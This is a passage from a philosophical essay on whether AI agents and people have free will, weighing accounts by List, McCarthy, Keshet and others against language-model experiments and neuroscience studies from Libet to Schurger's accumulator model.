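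List holds that explaining an act by an agent's goals already treats the agent as choosing among options, so a system that meets the first condition will usually meet the second. Someone who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping wants an explanation in terms of the car's goals, and giving one treats the car as having had alternatives in List's agent-level sense.

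For the third condition, List uses two counterfactuals. An intention is the difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

- If the agent had lacked the intention, it would not have performed the action.
- If the agent had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

Suppose the backup agent's software includes a timer that makes the agent delete the oldest backup at midnight, whatever it has decided. If the agent decides to delete that backup at midnight, the first statement is false, because the timer would have made it do so anyway. If a faulty connection loses half of the agent's commands, the second statement is false. With neither the timer nor the fault, both statements are true, and the agent's intention controls the deletion.

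The exact contents of the computer's memory fail the first counterfactual, because the machine would still have deleted the backup if one irrelevant bit had been different. List makes a similar point about a committee member who raises an arm to vote "yes". Her intention explains the raised arm, while a complete description of her brain at that moment is too detailed to be useful as a cause.

These conditions seem to admit very simple machines. We could describe a thermostat as "believing" that the room is too cold, "wanting" it warmer and turning on the heating. List therefore adds that we should ascribe free will to a system only when explaining it as a chooser is clearly better than explaining it some other way. The thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler.

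### Chess programs and the limits of our knowledge

McCarthy grants a chess program simple deterministic free will (SDFW), however well we understand its code, because it compares the results of its moves. List grants it no free will because we can redescribe the same program as a function that takes each board position to the next. This description doesn't involve choice, and he thinks it explains the play equally well.

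Describing a chess program as a function from positions to moves probably doesn't eliminate choice from the explanation. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write the function out as a table. In practice, it has to be stated as "go to the position that scores highest", which brings back both the goal and the rejected moves. List nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he says one might argue that an explanation that still needs the program's objective function hasn't really eliminated choice. If so, his own rule supports McCarthy's verdict. He can still say that "free will" suggests richer capacities than a chess program has, but that would be a reason to make the first condition stricter.

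The earlier worry that List's rule makes freedom depend on which explanations are feasible in practice is most pressing for language models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do. If they succeeded completely, a language model might end up in the same position as the chess program.

List has a possible reply, because he treats our need for an intentional explanation as an indicator of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes defines agency by it. List compares this need to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. On this view, better interpretability could show that we had been wrong about a system, but it couldn't remove a freedom the system really had.

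Much would also depend on what the researchers found. Suppose they studied a version of the backup agent built on a language model and found that it deletes a backup whenever the word "full" appears in the log, and that the reasons it prints have no effect. We would conclude that it had never weighed anything. If they instead found one internal state that tracks the value of the customer's records, another that tracks the need for space, and a process that compares them, they would know the mechanism completely, and it would be a comparison of options.

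It would be odd to say that a system had lost its free will just because somebody had understood it. List could avoid this by dropping the test of practical feasibility and asking whether the mechanism, once known, contains states that function as beliefs, goals and options. Free will would then no longer depend on our ignorance, but List's view would be very close to McCarthy's, and it would be hard to exclude the chess program.

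### Voyager and an imagined drone

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied these conditions to two agents built on language models. One is Voyager, which plays the open-ended exploring and building game Minecraft. Its language model proposes tasks and writes code to carry them out, and the agent saves working code to reuse later. The other is "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela judges that both meet all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He thinks we have to assume that such agents have free will to understand and predict them, and that the result applies broadly to current agents of this type.

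Voyager does fairly well by List's standards. Saying that it is digging because it needs iron for a pickaxe helps an observer predict its next steps, whereas listing the calculations inside the language model would not. Its tasks are in words, so anyone can also test for causal control by changing the task and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The drone is weaker evidence, because whoever invents a hypothetical machine can stipulate that it reasons in the required way.

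Martela says that these agents have "functional" free will, as distinct from "physical" free will. List finds the distinction misleading because it suggests that the functional kind is inferior, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. List also sets out the criteria but, unlike Martela, leaves open whether any existing system meets them.

### An experiment at temperature zero

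An earlier study, *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024), tried to observe compatibilist free will experimentally. Porter gave moral dilemmas to four language models, all now several generations old, and set the temperature to zero to make them deterministic. Porter looked for signs that the models deliberated, kept to their values and adjusted their decisions when the reasons changed.

In the main dilemma, a self-driving car must either kill two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its one passenger. Each model rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and chose between them. Porter then told the model that the passenger was its mother, and increased the number of pedestrians until the model chose to sacrifice her. In another round, friends watched and pleaded with the model. Finally, the model reviewed all its decisions.

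All four models sacrificed the passenger when she was a stranger and saved her when she was their mother. The number of pedestrians it took to change their minds varied widely:

| Model | Pedestrians needed before it sacrificed its mother | Pedestrians needed when friends pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

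When they reviewed their decisions, all four found inconsistencies. Three disagreed with some of their earlier decisions, and two proposed changes to how they made decisions.

Porter's experiment is too weak to provide compelling evidence, as Porter claims it does, that the models have key features of compatibilist free will. The hypothesis would have failed only if the decisions had stayed the same when the circumstances changed, and a spreadsheet that gives mothers extra weight would also change its answer. The models' choices fitted their ratings, but Porter had told them to base their choices on those ratings. Porter also asked them to reflect on any cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing one's own inconsistency, but a model trained on human writing could describe such discomfort without feeling any.

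Other problems make the numbers hard to rely on. Option A kills the passenger in the description of the method but the pedestrians in the results. Some ratings fall outside the scale, including one of −175. Each model has only one figure per stage, so we can't tell how much its answers would vary with the wording. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can differ because of the batching and rounding described earlier.

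### Whether language models have stable beliefs and preferences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump from 20 pedestrians to 500 makes it harder to argue that the model meets List's first condition. If a few pleading friends can raise the number 25-fold, "it values its mother as much as 20 strangers" is of little use in predicting what the model will do next. Distress to friends might count as a reason, but it hardly outweighs 480 lives. Porter reports that the models themselves concluded that social pressure had influenced them too much.

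List considers a similar objection about beliefs. A language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which suggests that it produces statistically likely text without believing any of it. In reply, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who argue that although training rewards a model only for predicting text, an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction, so beliefs could arise as a by-product. They regard the question as largely empirical. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the prompts varied.

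These findings are better evidence of beliefs than of desires, since a system can represent the world accurately without wanting anything. The evidence on preferences is mixed. When Anthropic tested whether its models endorse their constitution, one model always said it did and another seldom said so. The second model's preferences may still be stable, since usually withholding endorsement is also fairly consistent. Asking about one document many times is also an easier test than checking whether a preference persists across unrelated tasks.

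Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes how a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Keshet also cites a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues as evidence that language models don't reliably reason about morality as people do.

People are also inconsistent, and their answers can change with the wording of a question, so some instability can't disqualify a system. List also allows that free will comes in degrees. A reasonable standard is whether knowing a system's supposed preference helps us predict its behavior under new wordings and in new tasks. By that standard, Porter's models look weak on the value of a mother's life, though they may be much steadier about other things.

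Consistent answers would not show that a preference controls the system's behaviour. List's two counterfactuals suggest a test. Researchers could look for an internal state that seems to encode a goal, suppress it and see whether the behaviour associated with that goal stops. They could then strengthen the state in other situations and see whether the behaviour appears. This experiment is practical because engineers can alter a language model's internal activity while it runs.

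A state that works like a goal should lead to different actions in different circumstances. An agent with the goal of keeping space free should delete files on one server, compress them on another where deletion is forbidden, and do neither on a server with plenty of room. A change in behaviour would not be enough by itself. If strengthening a state made the backup agent mention disk space in every reply, the state might control only a topic. Changing the written instructions of an agent like Voyager is easier, but it shows only that the agent follows instructions, not that it has a preference of its own.

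### Sampling and authorship

Keshet accepts that we can judge a language model's output as right or wrong, but denies that the model is responsible for it. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
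4. Models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, lack both capacities and therefore lack free will in this sense.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something, and it is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, because the thought means something to her.

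Keshet argues that random sampling can't supply what is missing. When a model gives two different answers to the same prompt, the difference comes from the random draw, which doesn't make either answer more the model's own. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018) instead builds free will by combining a predictable choice with a random one, so that the entity can question its first choice. Keshet's argument is more convincing, for the same reason that chance didn't help the sampled backup agent. But neither List nor McCarthy relies on sampling, so the argument doesn't count against them.

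A reasoning model may produce several solutions and select the one that occurs most often. Keshet says this is still statistical selection, because the model doesn't recognise one solution as having better reasons behind it. Keshet therefore thinks language models fail even the compatibilist's test of responding to reasons.

Statistics and reasons can be compatible, though Keshet treats them as rivals. Electrical and chemical signals produce everything a person says, but she may still say it for a reason. Similarly, a model might track reasons through learned statistical patterns, and whether it does is an empirical question. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete, because it has models generate text only after they have learned to predict human writing. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes reinforcement learning in which models generate new chains of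 reasoning during training and receive rewards for good ones.

Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. A chatbot that defends promise-keeping today may have no record of doing so tomorrow, so it is hard to see how its words could bind it. A long-running agent that recorded its promises, checked its plans against them and admitted when it had broken one would behave much more like someone with commitments. Keshet would presumably say that the promises still meant nothing to the agent. No behaviour could then settle the dispute, which would depend entirely on the idea of intrinsic intentionality.

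### Whether an agent has to sustain itself

Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are autonomous agents, but their reasons come from the study of living things. They require an agent to have individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. An agent has individuality if it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It has normativity if its own continued existence makes some things good for it and others bad. It has interactional asymmetry if it, more than its environment, is the source of their interactions.

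A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It makes its own parts and the membrane around them, it needs sugar to keep doing so, and it changes direction to get more. ChatGPT doesn't maintain itself. People set the goals of its training, and it acts only in response to a prompt.

Developers turn language models into software agents by adding memory, planning, self-checking, tools and communication with other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions can make a model more of a source of its own actions, because it can rewrite the text that guides its next step. But they don't think the additions give it individuality or norms of its own.

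The requirement of self-maintenance is hard to apply even to people. A patient on life support depends on machines and nurses to stay alive, but she can still choose to refuse an operation. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that her identity as an agent doesn't rest only on her metabolism, since they allow that a network of habits can sustain itself by shaping what a person does. But software might eventually have habits in this sense. If a software agent's notes guide its actions and its actions determine which notes it keeps, its character could persist through its own activity. Nothing would yet be good or bad for the agent, unless keeping that character counts as good for it. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that it is hard to deny agency to language models on the older view that a mind is a system for processing information, so their verdict depends on how strong their case against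 that view is.

### Impelled or inclined

According to Noam Chomsky, Descartes thought that a machine can be impelled to act but not inclined, while human beings are often inclined but not impelled. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* applies this contrast to language models. What people say suits the situation, but no identifiable stimulus determines it. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli, Chomsky objected that we identify the stimulus only after we hear the response. A language model, by contrast, produces an output whenever it gets an input, and only then.

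The paper extends this claim to agents that work for long periods. It finds that all eighteen designs in a published catalogue of such agents serve goals that people gave them. It also discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days the agents had written more than 120,000 posts, and some had founded a religion. But people had to register the agents and direct them to post, and a "heartbeat" function periodically prompted them to take part.

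A prompt starts a model running, but that doesn't explain why the model gives one answer instead of another. If an agent reads a hundred pages of logs and then deletes a backup, an engineer may be able to tell which line mattered only after seeing what the agent did. Chomsky's objection to Skinner, that he could identify the stimulus only after seeing the response, then also applies to explaining the agent's behavior by its input.

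The heartbeat also looks less like an outside force if we count the timer as part of the agent. Hunger prompts an animal to act in a similar way, and we don't usually treat hunger as external to the animal. In List's view, free will belongs to the whole system, not to the computer or any other component. He compares a system that waits for prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Someone gave it the task, but the drone makes many choices while carrying it out.

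The claim that people are not impelled is also open to doubt. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* allows that scientists might one day explain ordinary speech, perhaps with a different idea of causation. If they did, people might be impelled too. The contrast between people and machines may therefore depend partly on our present ignorance of the brain, just as List's rule seemed to depend on our ignorance of machines.

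### Whether choosing requires experience

In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that List can't leave conscious experience out of his account. To choose between options, an agent needs beliefs and desires with definite content. Drawing on David Pitt, Terence Horgan and George Graham, MacBride holds that phenomenal experience, or what it is like to be the subject, determines that content. An agent without experience might therefore lack the definite beliefs and desires it needs to compare its options. MacBride calls this state choice paralysis.

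The backup agent's internal label "oldest backup" might refer to the copy with the oldest data or to the file with the earliest date. These are usually the same file, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one the label refers to. If nothing else settles it, there may be no fact about what the agent decided to delete.

An agent like this would still delete a file, so it wouldn't literally be paralysed. MacBride must mean that it acts without choosing. We could also test it on a night when the two descriptions apply to different files. A critic could then propose another pair of meanings that the test doesn't separate, but an outside observer of a human being would face the same difficulty. MacBride thinks our inner experience settles which meaning we have in mind, but it isn't obvious how a feeling could make a thought be about the data instead of the date.

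List argues that free will does not require consciousness. He thinks a being that behaved exactly as we do but experienced nothing could still be an agent with options and control over its acts. MacBride replies that this follows only from List's decision to study free will from an outside observer's point of view. List's argument does assume that point of view, but he can defend it as the only way to test a system whose experience, if any, nobody can observe.

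### The tests side by side

The table compares a thermostat, a chess program that looks ahead, a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, and a software agent that works for weeks with tools and stored notes. Several entries apply a test to systems its author did not discuss. For example, Porter rated a thermostat and a language model, but not a chess program or a long-running agent.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Long-running agent |
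|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy: does it compare the consequences of its options? | No | Yes, in a minimal way | Only if it does so while producing its answer | Yes, if the comparison determines what it does |
| List: is it clearly best to explain it as a chooser? | No | No, though his reason is open to doubt | Possibly, if its preferences are stable enough | A better candidate, and Martela says yes of Voyager |
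| Porter: does it deliberate, keep to its values and respond to reasons? | Hardly, so no moral agency | Only within the game | Yes, to a medium degree of moral agency | At least as much as a chatbot |
| Keshet: does it make commitments that mean something to it? | No | No | No | No, even if it keeps a record of its promises |
| Barandiaran and Almendros: does it sustain itself, have its own norms and originate its actions? | No | No | No | Partly originates its actions, but fails the rest |
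| *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*: does it act appropriately without an identifiable stimulus? | No | No | No | No, because its actions trace back to inputs |
| MacBride: does experience give its beliefs and desires definite content? | Only if it has experiences | Only if it has experiences | Only if it has experiences | Only if it has experiences |

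## The feeling of choosing in people and in language models

MacBride argues that nothing can choose without experience. People do experience choosing, and since the 1980s neuroscientists have studied how that experience relates to what the brain is doing. Some of their results are often said to show that the conscious will does nothing, because the brain starts an act before the person feels any wish to perform it. That conclusion depends on what the experiments measured, and most of them timed finger movements made for no particular reason.

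### Timing the urge to move

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked students to flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and others on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. As *From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains, this shift is hardly visible in a single movement, so researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Libet's team averaged 40 movements at a time.

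The results come from five students. In some series of 40 movements, they said they had planned a few ahead. In the other series they said every movement was spontaneous, and the researchers divided those series by the shape of the readiness potential. All times in the table are averages, in milliseconds (ms) before the muscle became active.

| Kind of series | Number of series | Start of the readiness potential | Reported urge |
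|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned ahead | 12 | 1,025 | 233 |
| All spontaneous, earlier rise | 20 | 535 | 192 |
| All spontaneous, later rise | 5 | 270 | 183 |

The students' reports were slightly inaccurate. They placed a faint pulse on the hand about 50 ms too early on average, and reported "actually moving" about 85 ms before the muscle became active. Errors of this size might account for the gap in the last row, but not for a gap of a third of a second. In 2021, Braun, Wessler and Friese pooled the later studies that used Libet's method and found the same order of events. Few of those studies bore directly on the gap between the brain activity and the urge, so its size is still uncertain.

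A cause can't come after its effect. *Volition and the Brain* reconstructs Libet as reasoning that a wish someone first feels 200 ms before moving therefore can't have started a process that was already under way. This is a good objection to the idea that a conscious decision starts the whole process from nothing, but it doesn't show that the wish has no effect on what happens next. A smoke alarm sounds only after a fire has started, and people still leave the building because of it. Libet thought a person could use the last moments to stop the movement, and his students reported occasional urges that they didn't act on.

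Compatibilists have always accepted that decisions can have earlier causes. If determinism is true, the causes of a wrist movement go back much further than half a second. Evidence that people's thinking makes no difference to what they do would challenge compatibilism, but the order of two events in the last second before a movement does not show that thinking makes no difference.

### Predicting a choice before the person reports it

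The readiness potential might be general preparation that is the same whatever a person is about to do. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues therefore gave twelve people a choice between two buttons. A scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen across their brains every two seconds while they watched letters that changed twice a second. They pressed the left or right button when they felt the urge, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They waited about 22 seconds on average before pressing, and about nine times in ten they reported deciding in the second before they pressed.

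Soon and colleagues trained a program to tell the scans before left presses from the scans before right presses. Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one further back in the parietal lobe, carried information about the coming choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because blood oxygen lags behind nerve cell activity, the researchers estimated that this information first appeared up to 10 seconds before the decision.

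In those early seconds the program's accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and random guessing would have given 50%. We can measure the gain in bits, where complete uncertainty between two equally likely buttons is 1 bit. A program that is right 60% of the time leaves

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits,

so it removes only about 3% of the uncertainty. Aaronson's program for guessing whether a person would press G or H did better than that, at about 70%, with nothing to go on except the person's earlier key presses. The people in the scanner pressed in sequences that looked random, so that kind of habit doesn't explain the result, but an edge of ten points over chance threatens freedom even less than Aaronson's program did.

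The scanner may have given a blurred picture of a decision that the brain had already made, or the person may have had a slight early leaning that later events often overturned. The experiment can't show which happened. In a press release from the news service idw, the researchers said they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these regions have prepared. They also ran a version in which people consciously chose a hand when a signal told them to choose, and the same frontal region carried information about that choice, so activity there doesn't show that a decision is unconscious.

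Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded nerve cells directly. Their twelve participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began. They did Libet's task by pressing a key on a laptop. The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells. In the middle of the frontal lobe, 128 of 760 units (17%) began firing faster or slower before the reported urge, compared with only 20 of 259 (8%) in the temporal lobe.

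A program could use the activity of 256 units in the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to prepare movements, to recognise in a single trial that a decision was coming. It was right more than 80% of the time, 700 ms before the patients reported feeling the urge. The researchers also found that errors of up to about 200 ms in the reported timing of the urge would hardly change the number of units that responded early.

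This accuracy is much higher than in the scanner study, but the program had an easier task. It distinguished the activity shortly before an urge from the activity a second or two earlier, in trials that all ended with a key press. It did not have to detect a coming movement within long periods when nothing happened. The 256 units also came from different patients, and the researchers combined them as if they came from one brain. With 37 units recorded together in one session, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge.

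Fried and colleagues suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined firing of certain brain cells crosses a threshold. If a decision is the crossing of a threshold, the earlier activity may be a build-up that could still have ended without a decision.

### A rise that nobody planned

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, developed this idea into the most influential challenge to Libet's conclusion. They propose that the readiness potential is largely a by-product of averaging. Their model is a leaky stochastic accumulator, a quantity that a steady push raises, a leak lowers and random noise jostles. If x is the level of activity in the system that starts movements, each small step of time Δt changes it like this:

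x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt.

Here I is the push, k is the strength of the leak, c is the size of the noise, and ξ is a random number drawn afresh at each step. The model produces a movement in the following way:

1. The person has agreed to move at some point, so there is a weak, steady push towards moving. It raises x at first.
2. The leak grows as x grows. Without noise, x would level off at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. If I were 0.1 and k were 0.5, it would level off at 0.2.
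3. The threshold for moving is higher than that, say 0.3. The push alone would never produce a movement.
4. Noise makes x wander above and below its resting level. The leak removes each disturbance only gradually, so x tends to stay high for a while once it is high.
5. Sooner or later x happens to reach the threshold. That is the decision to move now, and the hand moves about 150 ms later.

Researchers then line up many trials at the moment of movement and average backwards from there. Just before x reached the threshold, it must have been high in every trial, or there would have been no movement. A little earlier it was usually fairly high, and several seconds earlier it could have been anywhere in its normal range. The average therefore rises smoothly, starting a second or more before the movement, even though no plan began then in any trial.

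The same thing would happen with share prices. Suppose an investor sells a share the first time it reaches £110, and its price wanders at random around £100. If we average the price charts for the weeks before many such sales, the average line climbs steadily to £110. But the investor did not decide to sell when each climb began, and many similar climbs ended at £105 without a sale.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model on 16 people. They chose its settings to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential, with a squared correlation of 0.96. This is better evidence for the model than if they had chosen the settings to match that shape.

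In their second test, people waiting for an urge to press a button sometimes heard a click, which was the signal to press as fast as they could. If activity constantly drifts towards and away from the threshold, the fastest presses should come when it is already close. The recordings before the fastest third of responses showed a slow negative shift, compared with the slowest third, that began well before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click because its timing was unpredictable. The researchers also excluded the trials, about 4%, in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

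Libet assumed that the brain makes its decision when the readiness potential begins. In the accumulator model, the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement. The people in this experiment reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 ms before they moved. They may therefore have been right about when they decided, in which case there was no half-second when the brain had already decided without them.

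The model doesn't show that the conscious urge causes the movement. Schurger and colleagues say that it doesn't address the urge, and that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does. If random fluctuations settle the exact moment when a wrist moves, the person has no more control over that moment than the sampled backup agent has over its draws. She exercises control earlier, when she agrees to take part and to move some time soon, which brings the activity close to the threshold.

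In a later study, *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead when they liked, and in others they skipped only on instruction. Their brain activity became more similar across trials before the skips they chose, and more so than before the instructed ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this if its noise decreased before the skip, which suggests a consistent process of preparation that the simple model leaves out. The more recent *Probing for intentions* reports that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. Both sides can accept this, since the early activity might be unconscious preparation or no preparation at all.

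### Choices with something at stake

*Action fluency and conscious intention* describes four features that help to make an action voluntary. The agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous or new, nothing outside triggers it directly, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. The movements in Libet's task are spontaneous and have no direct outside trigger, but they hardly serve a goal or respond to reasons. Libet told his students to let the urge to move appear on its own, without planning. They had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so a random process would choose the moment just as well.

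In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with choices that mattered. They showed people pairs of charities and asked them to pick one by pressing a key. In some trials, the choice could determine which charity received a $1,000 donation. In others, both charities would receive the same amount regardless of the choice. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

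We would expect this result if the readiness potential comes from noise drifting to a threshold, because noise should have little effect when a person has a reason to prefer one charity. The result also makes it risky to generalise from wrist movements to choices about crimes or careers. The backup agent may break a tie between two equally old backups with a random draw, but watching that would tell an engineer very little about how it decides when one of them is the only copy. The experiment doesn't show that conscious thought produces the choices that matter, since some other unconscious process might produce them.

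### When the feeling is wrong

A person's feeling of choosing can mislead her about whether she did something, when she did it or why. Such errors don't show that her conscious intentions have no effect on her acts, which is a separate claim.

In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley found one way to distort the feeling of choosing. Two people rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a screen full of small objects. About every half-minute they stopped, and each rated how much she had intended that stop. One of them was secretly working with the experimenters and, on some trials, forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. On these trials the real participant also heard the word "swan" through headphones. She tended to rate the stop as more intended if she heard the word a few seconds before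 it than if she heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

Wegner concluded that we feel we have willed an act when a thought comes shortly before it, fits it and is its only obvious cause. On this account the feeling is an inference, and the swan trials are good evidence that it can be wrong. They don't support Wegner's further claim that conscious will is an illusion, because the experimenters arranged for the participant's thought to have no effect. When nobody interferes, a thought that comes shortly before an act and fits it may well be its cause, and then the inference is correct.

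People can also make small voluntary movements without first feeling an urge to make them. When Libet's team asked the students whether any movement had surprised them, three of the five said that a few had come without any urge beforehand. This is some evidence that the will, understood as a felt urge, sometimes plays no part in causing a movement. But the students had already agreed to make these wrist movements, and nobody would expect people to make a major decision, such as selling a house, without being aware of it beforehand.

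The feeling also affects how people experience time. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and to report the time of each event from a clock like Libet's. People placed the key press later and the tone earlier than when either happened alone, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. Psychologists call the shortening of the gap intentional binding, and many have used it to measure the sense of being in control without asking people about it.

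Intentional binding may have less to do with intention than its name suggests. A later experiment found a similar effect when people watched a virtual hand press a button, which suggests that seeing one event cause another may be enough. Either way, people's sense of when they acted depends partly on what happens afterwards. The reported time of the urge is therefore less reliable than Libet's tables suggest. This weakens the argument that the will comes too late, and it doesn't support the claim that the will does nothing.

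People can also be wrong about what they chose. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On some trials he used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead. Most people didn't notice, and they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

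These explanations can't be accurate reports of why people chose as they did. So people sometimes make up reasons afterwards without knowing it, and their honest explanations of other choices may be less reliable than they sound. But the original choice may still have had reasons. For example, a man may prefer one face because it resembles his sister's, then cite the earrings on the other face when asked to explain his choice.

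None of the three experiments shows that conscious intentions have no effect on what people do, and there is everyday evidence that intentions matter. People who form a specific plan, such as taking a pill straight after brushing their teeth, do what they intended more often than people with only a general aim. A critic can reply that the brain state behind the plan causes the action and that being conscious of the plan adds nothing. This raises a serious question about consciousness, but on List's account it doesn't raise one about free will, because causal control doesn't require consciousness.

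### Machines with access to their own options

If the feeling of choosing is partly an inference from information about one's own mind, a machine might have that information too. McCarthy thought people feel they have free will because they decide using a picture of the world in which several actions are possible, and because they can observe the stage at which they have identified the options but not yet picked one. He thought chess programs had free will in his simple sense but weren't conscious of it, because they had no such access to their own search.

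The backup agent would come closer to meeting his condition if it could read its own list halfway through and write, "I can wait or delete the backup, and I have not decided yet." That would be a true report about its list. McCarthy said that such a report, spoken or thought, constitutes the human sensation of free will. This conclusion is too quick, because a program with no list could print the same sentence, and even one that consulted its list might feel nothing.

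*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) applies the Blums' Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of a mind, to the old puzzle that theory counts against free will while experience supports it. The machine has many specialised processors, which make up its long-term memory, and a short-term memory that holds one item at a time. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a small piece of information, such as an idea, a question or an answer. The pieces compete, and the winner enters short-term memory, which immediately broadcasts it to all the processors. The Blums call a broadcast piece a conscious thought. Work that the processors do without a broadcast is unconscious.

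Suppose the backup agent had this design. One processor submits "The disk is full, so what should I do?" and wins, so every processor receives the question. Others submit "delete the oldest backup" and "wait for a human", and each wins in turn. Then a processor that tracks customers submits "the oldest backup may be the only copy". The broadcasts continue until the agent settles on an option. For the Blums, this sequence of broadcasts is the feeling of free will. Through it, the machine knows that it has choices, can evaluate them and can take credit for the decision.

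The machine can explain its decision only from the information that was broadcast. It has no record of most of what its processors did, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere, and the machine may fill the gap with a general explanation. A human mind built in a similar way would be susceptible to choice blindness, because the part that gives reasons would not have access to everything that produced the choice.

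The design also shows why Libet's order of events is less alarming than it looks. In a Conscious Turing Machine, a processor has to produce a thought, and the thought has to win the competition, before the machine can be conscious of it, so unconscious activity precedes every conscious thought. The broadcasts still matter, because every processor receives them and can change its next submission in response. If the warning about the only copy had lost the competition, the agent might have deleted the backup.

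Like McCarthy and Hayes, Blum and Blum point out that a machine that is still deciding doesn't know what it will do, and they emphasise that this is because computation takes time. They think our impression of free will comes from recognising that we have choices and need to think more to settle on one. They disagree with the physicist Seth Lloyd, who thinks it comes from the unpredictability of our own decisions. Blum and Blum's view fits experience better. A man who feels a sneeze coming can't predict exactly when it will arrive, but he doesn't feel that he is choosing the moment.

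Under one definition, a machine's decision is autonomous if the machine bases it on what it knows, even under a threat of pain or death. The decision would not be autonomous if an operator added a processor whose submissions always won. This distinction is useful for engineers, but autonomy in this sense is weaker than the freedom that matters for blame, since we usually excuse a cashier who hands over money at gunpoint.

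The weakest step in the Blums' account is from broadcasting to feeling. They define a conscious thought as one that is broadcast, and they put the word "feeling" in quotation marks when they explain how the machine comes to have it. Their account explains how a deterministic machine could have accurate information about its own deliberation and believe that it chooses. But someone could accept every detail of the design and still doubt that the machine feels anything.

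### Words that a model disowns

A language model can write about its choices, but it could have learned to do so from human writing, without examining its own internal state. To test whether it has the kind of access that McCarthy and the Blums describe, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's reports change too.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran an experiment of this kind on Claude models. The experimenters asked a model a question and then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. When they asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. They then repeated the test, but added the pattern that normally represents bread to the model's internal activity before the planted word. The model was then much more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason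 for having said it.

The conversation was the same in both versions, so a model that judged only by rereading the text should have answered the same way both times. Its answers differed, which suggests that it was checking the word against its earlier internal activity, roughly as a person might ask herself whether she had been thinking of bread. This is better evidence than a model's answer about whether it endorses its values, because the experimenters knew what they had put inside the model.

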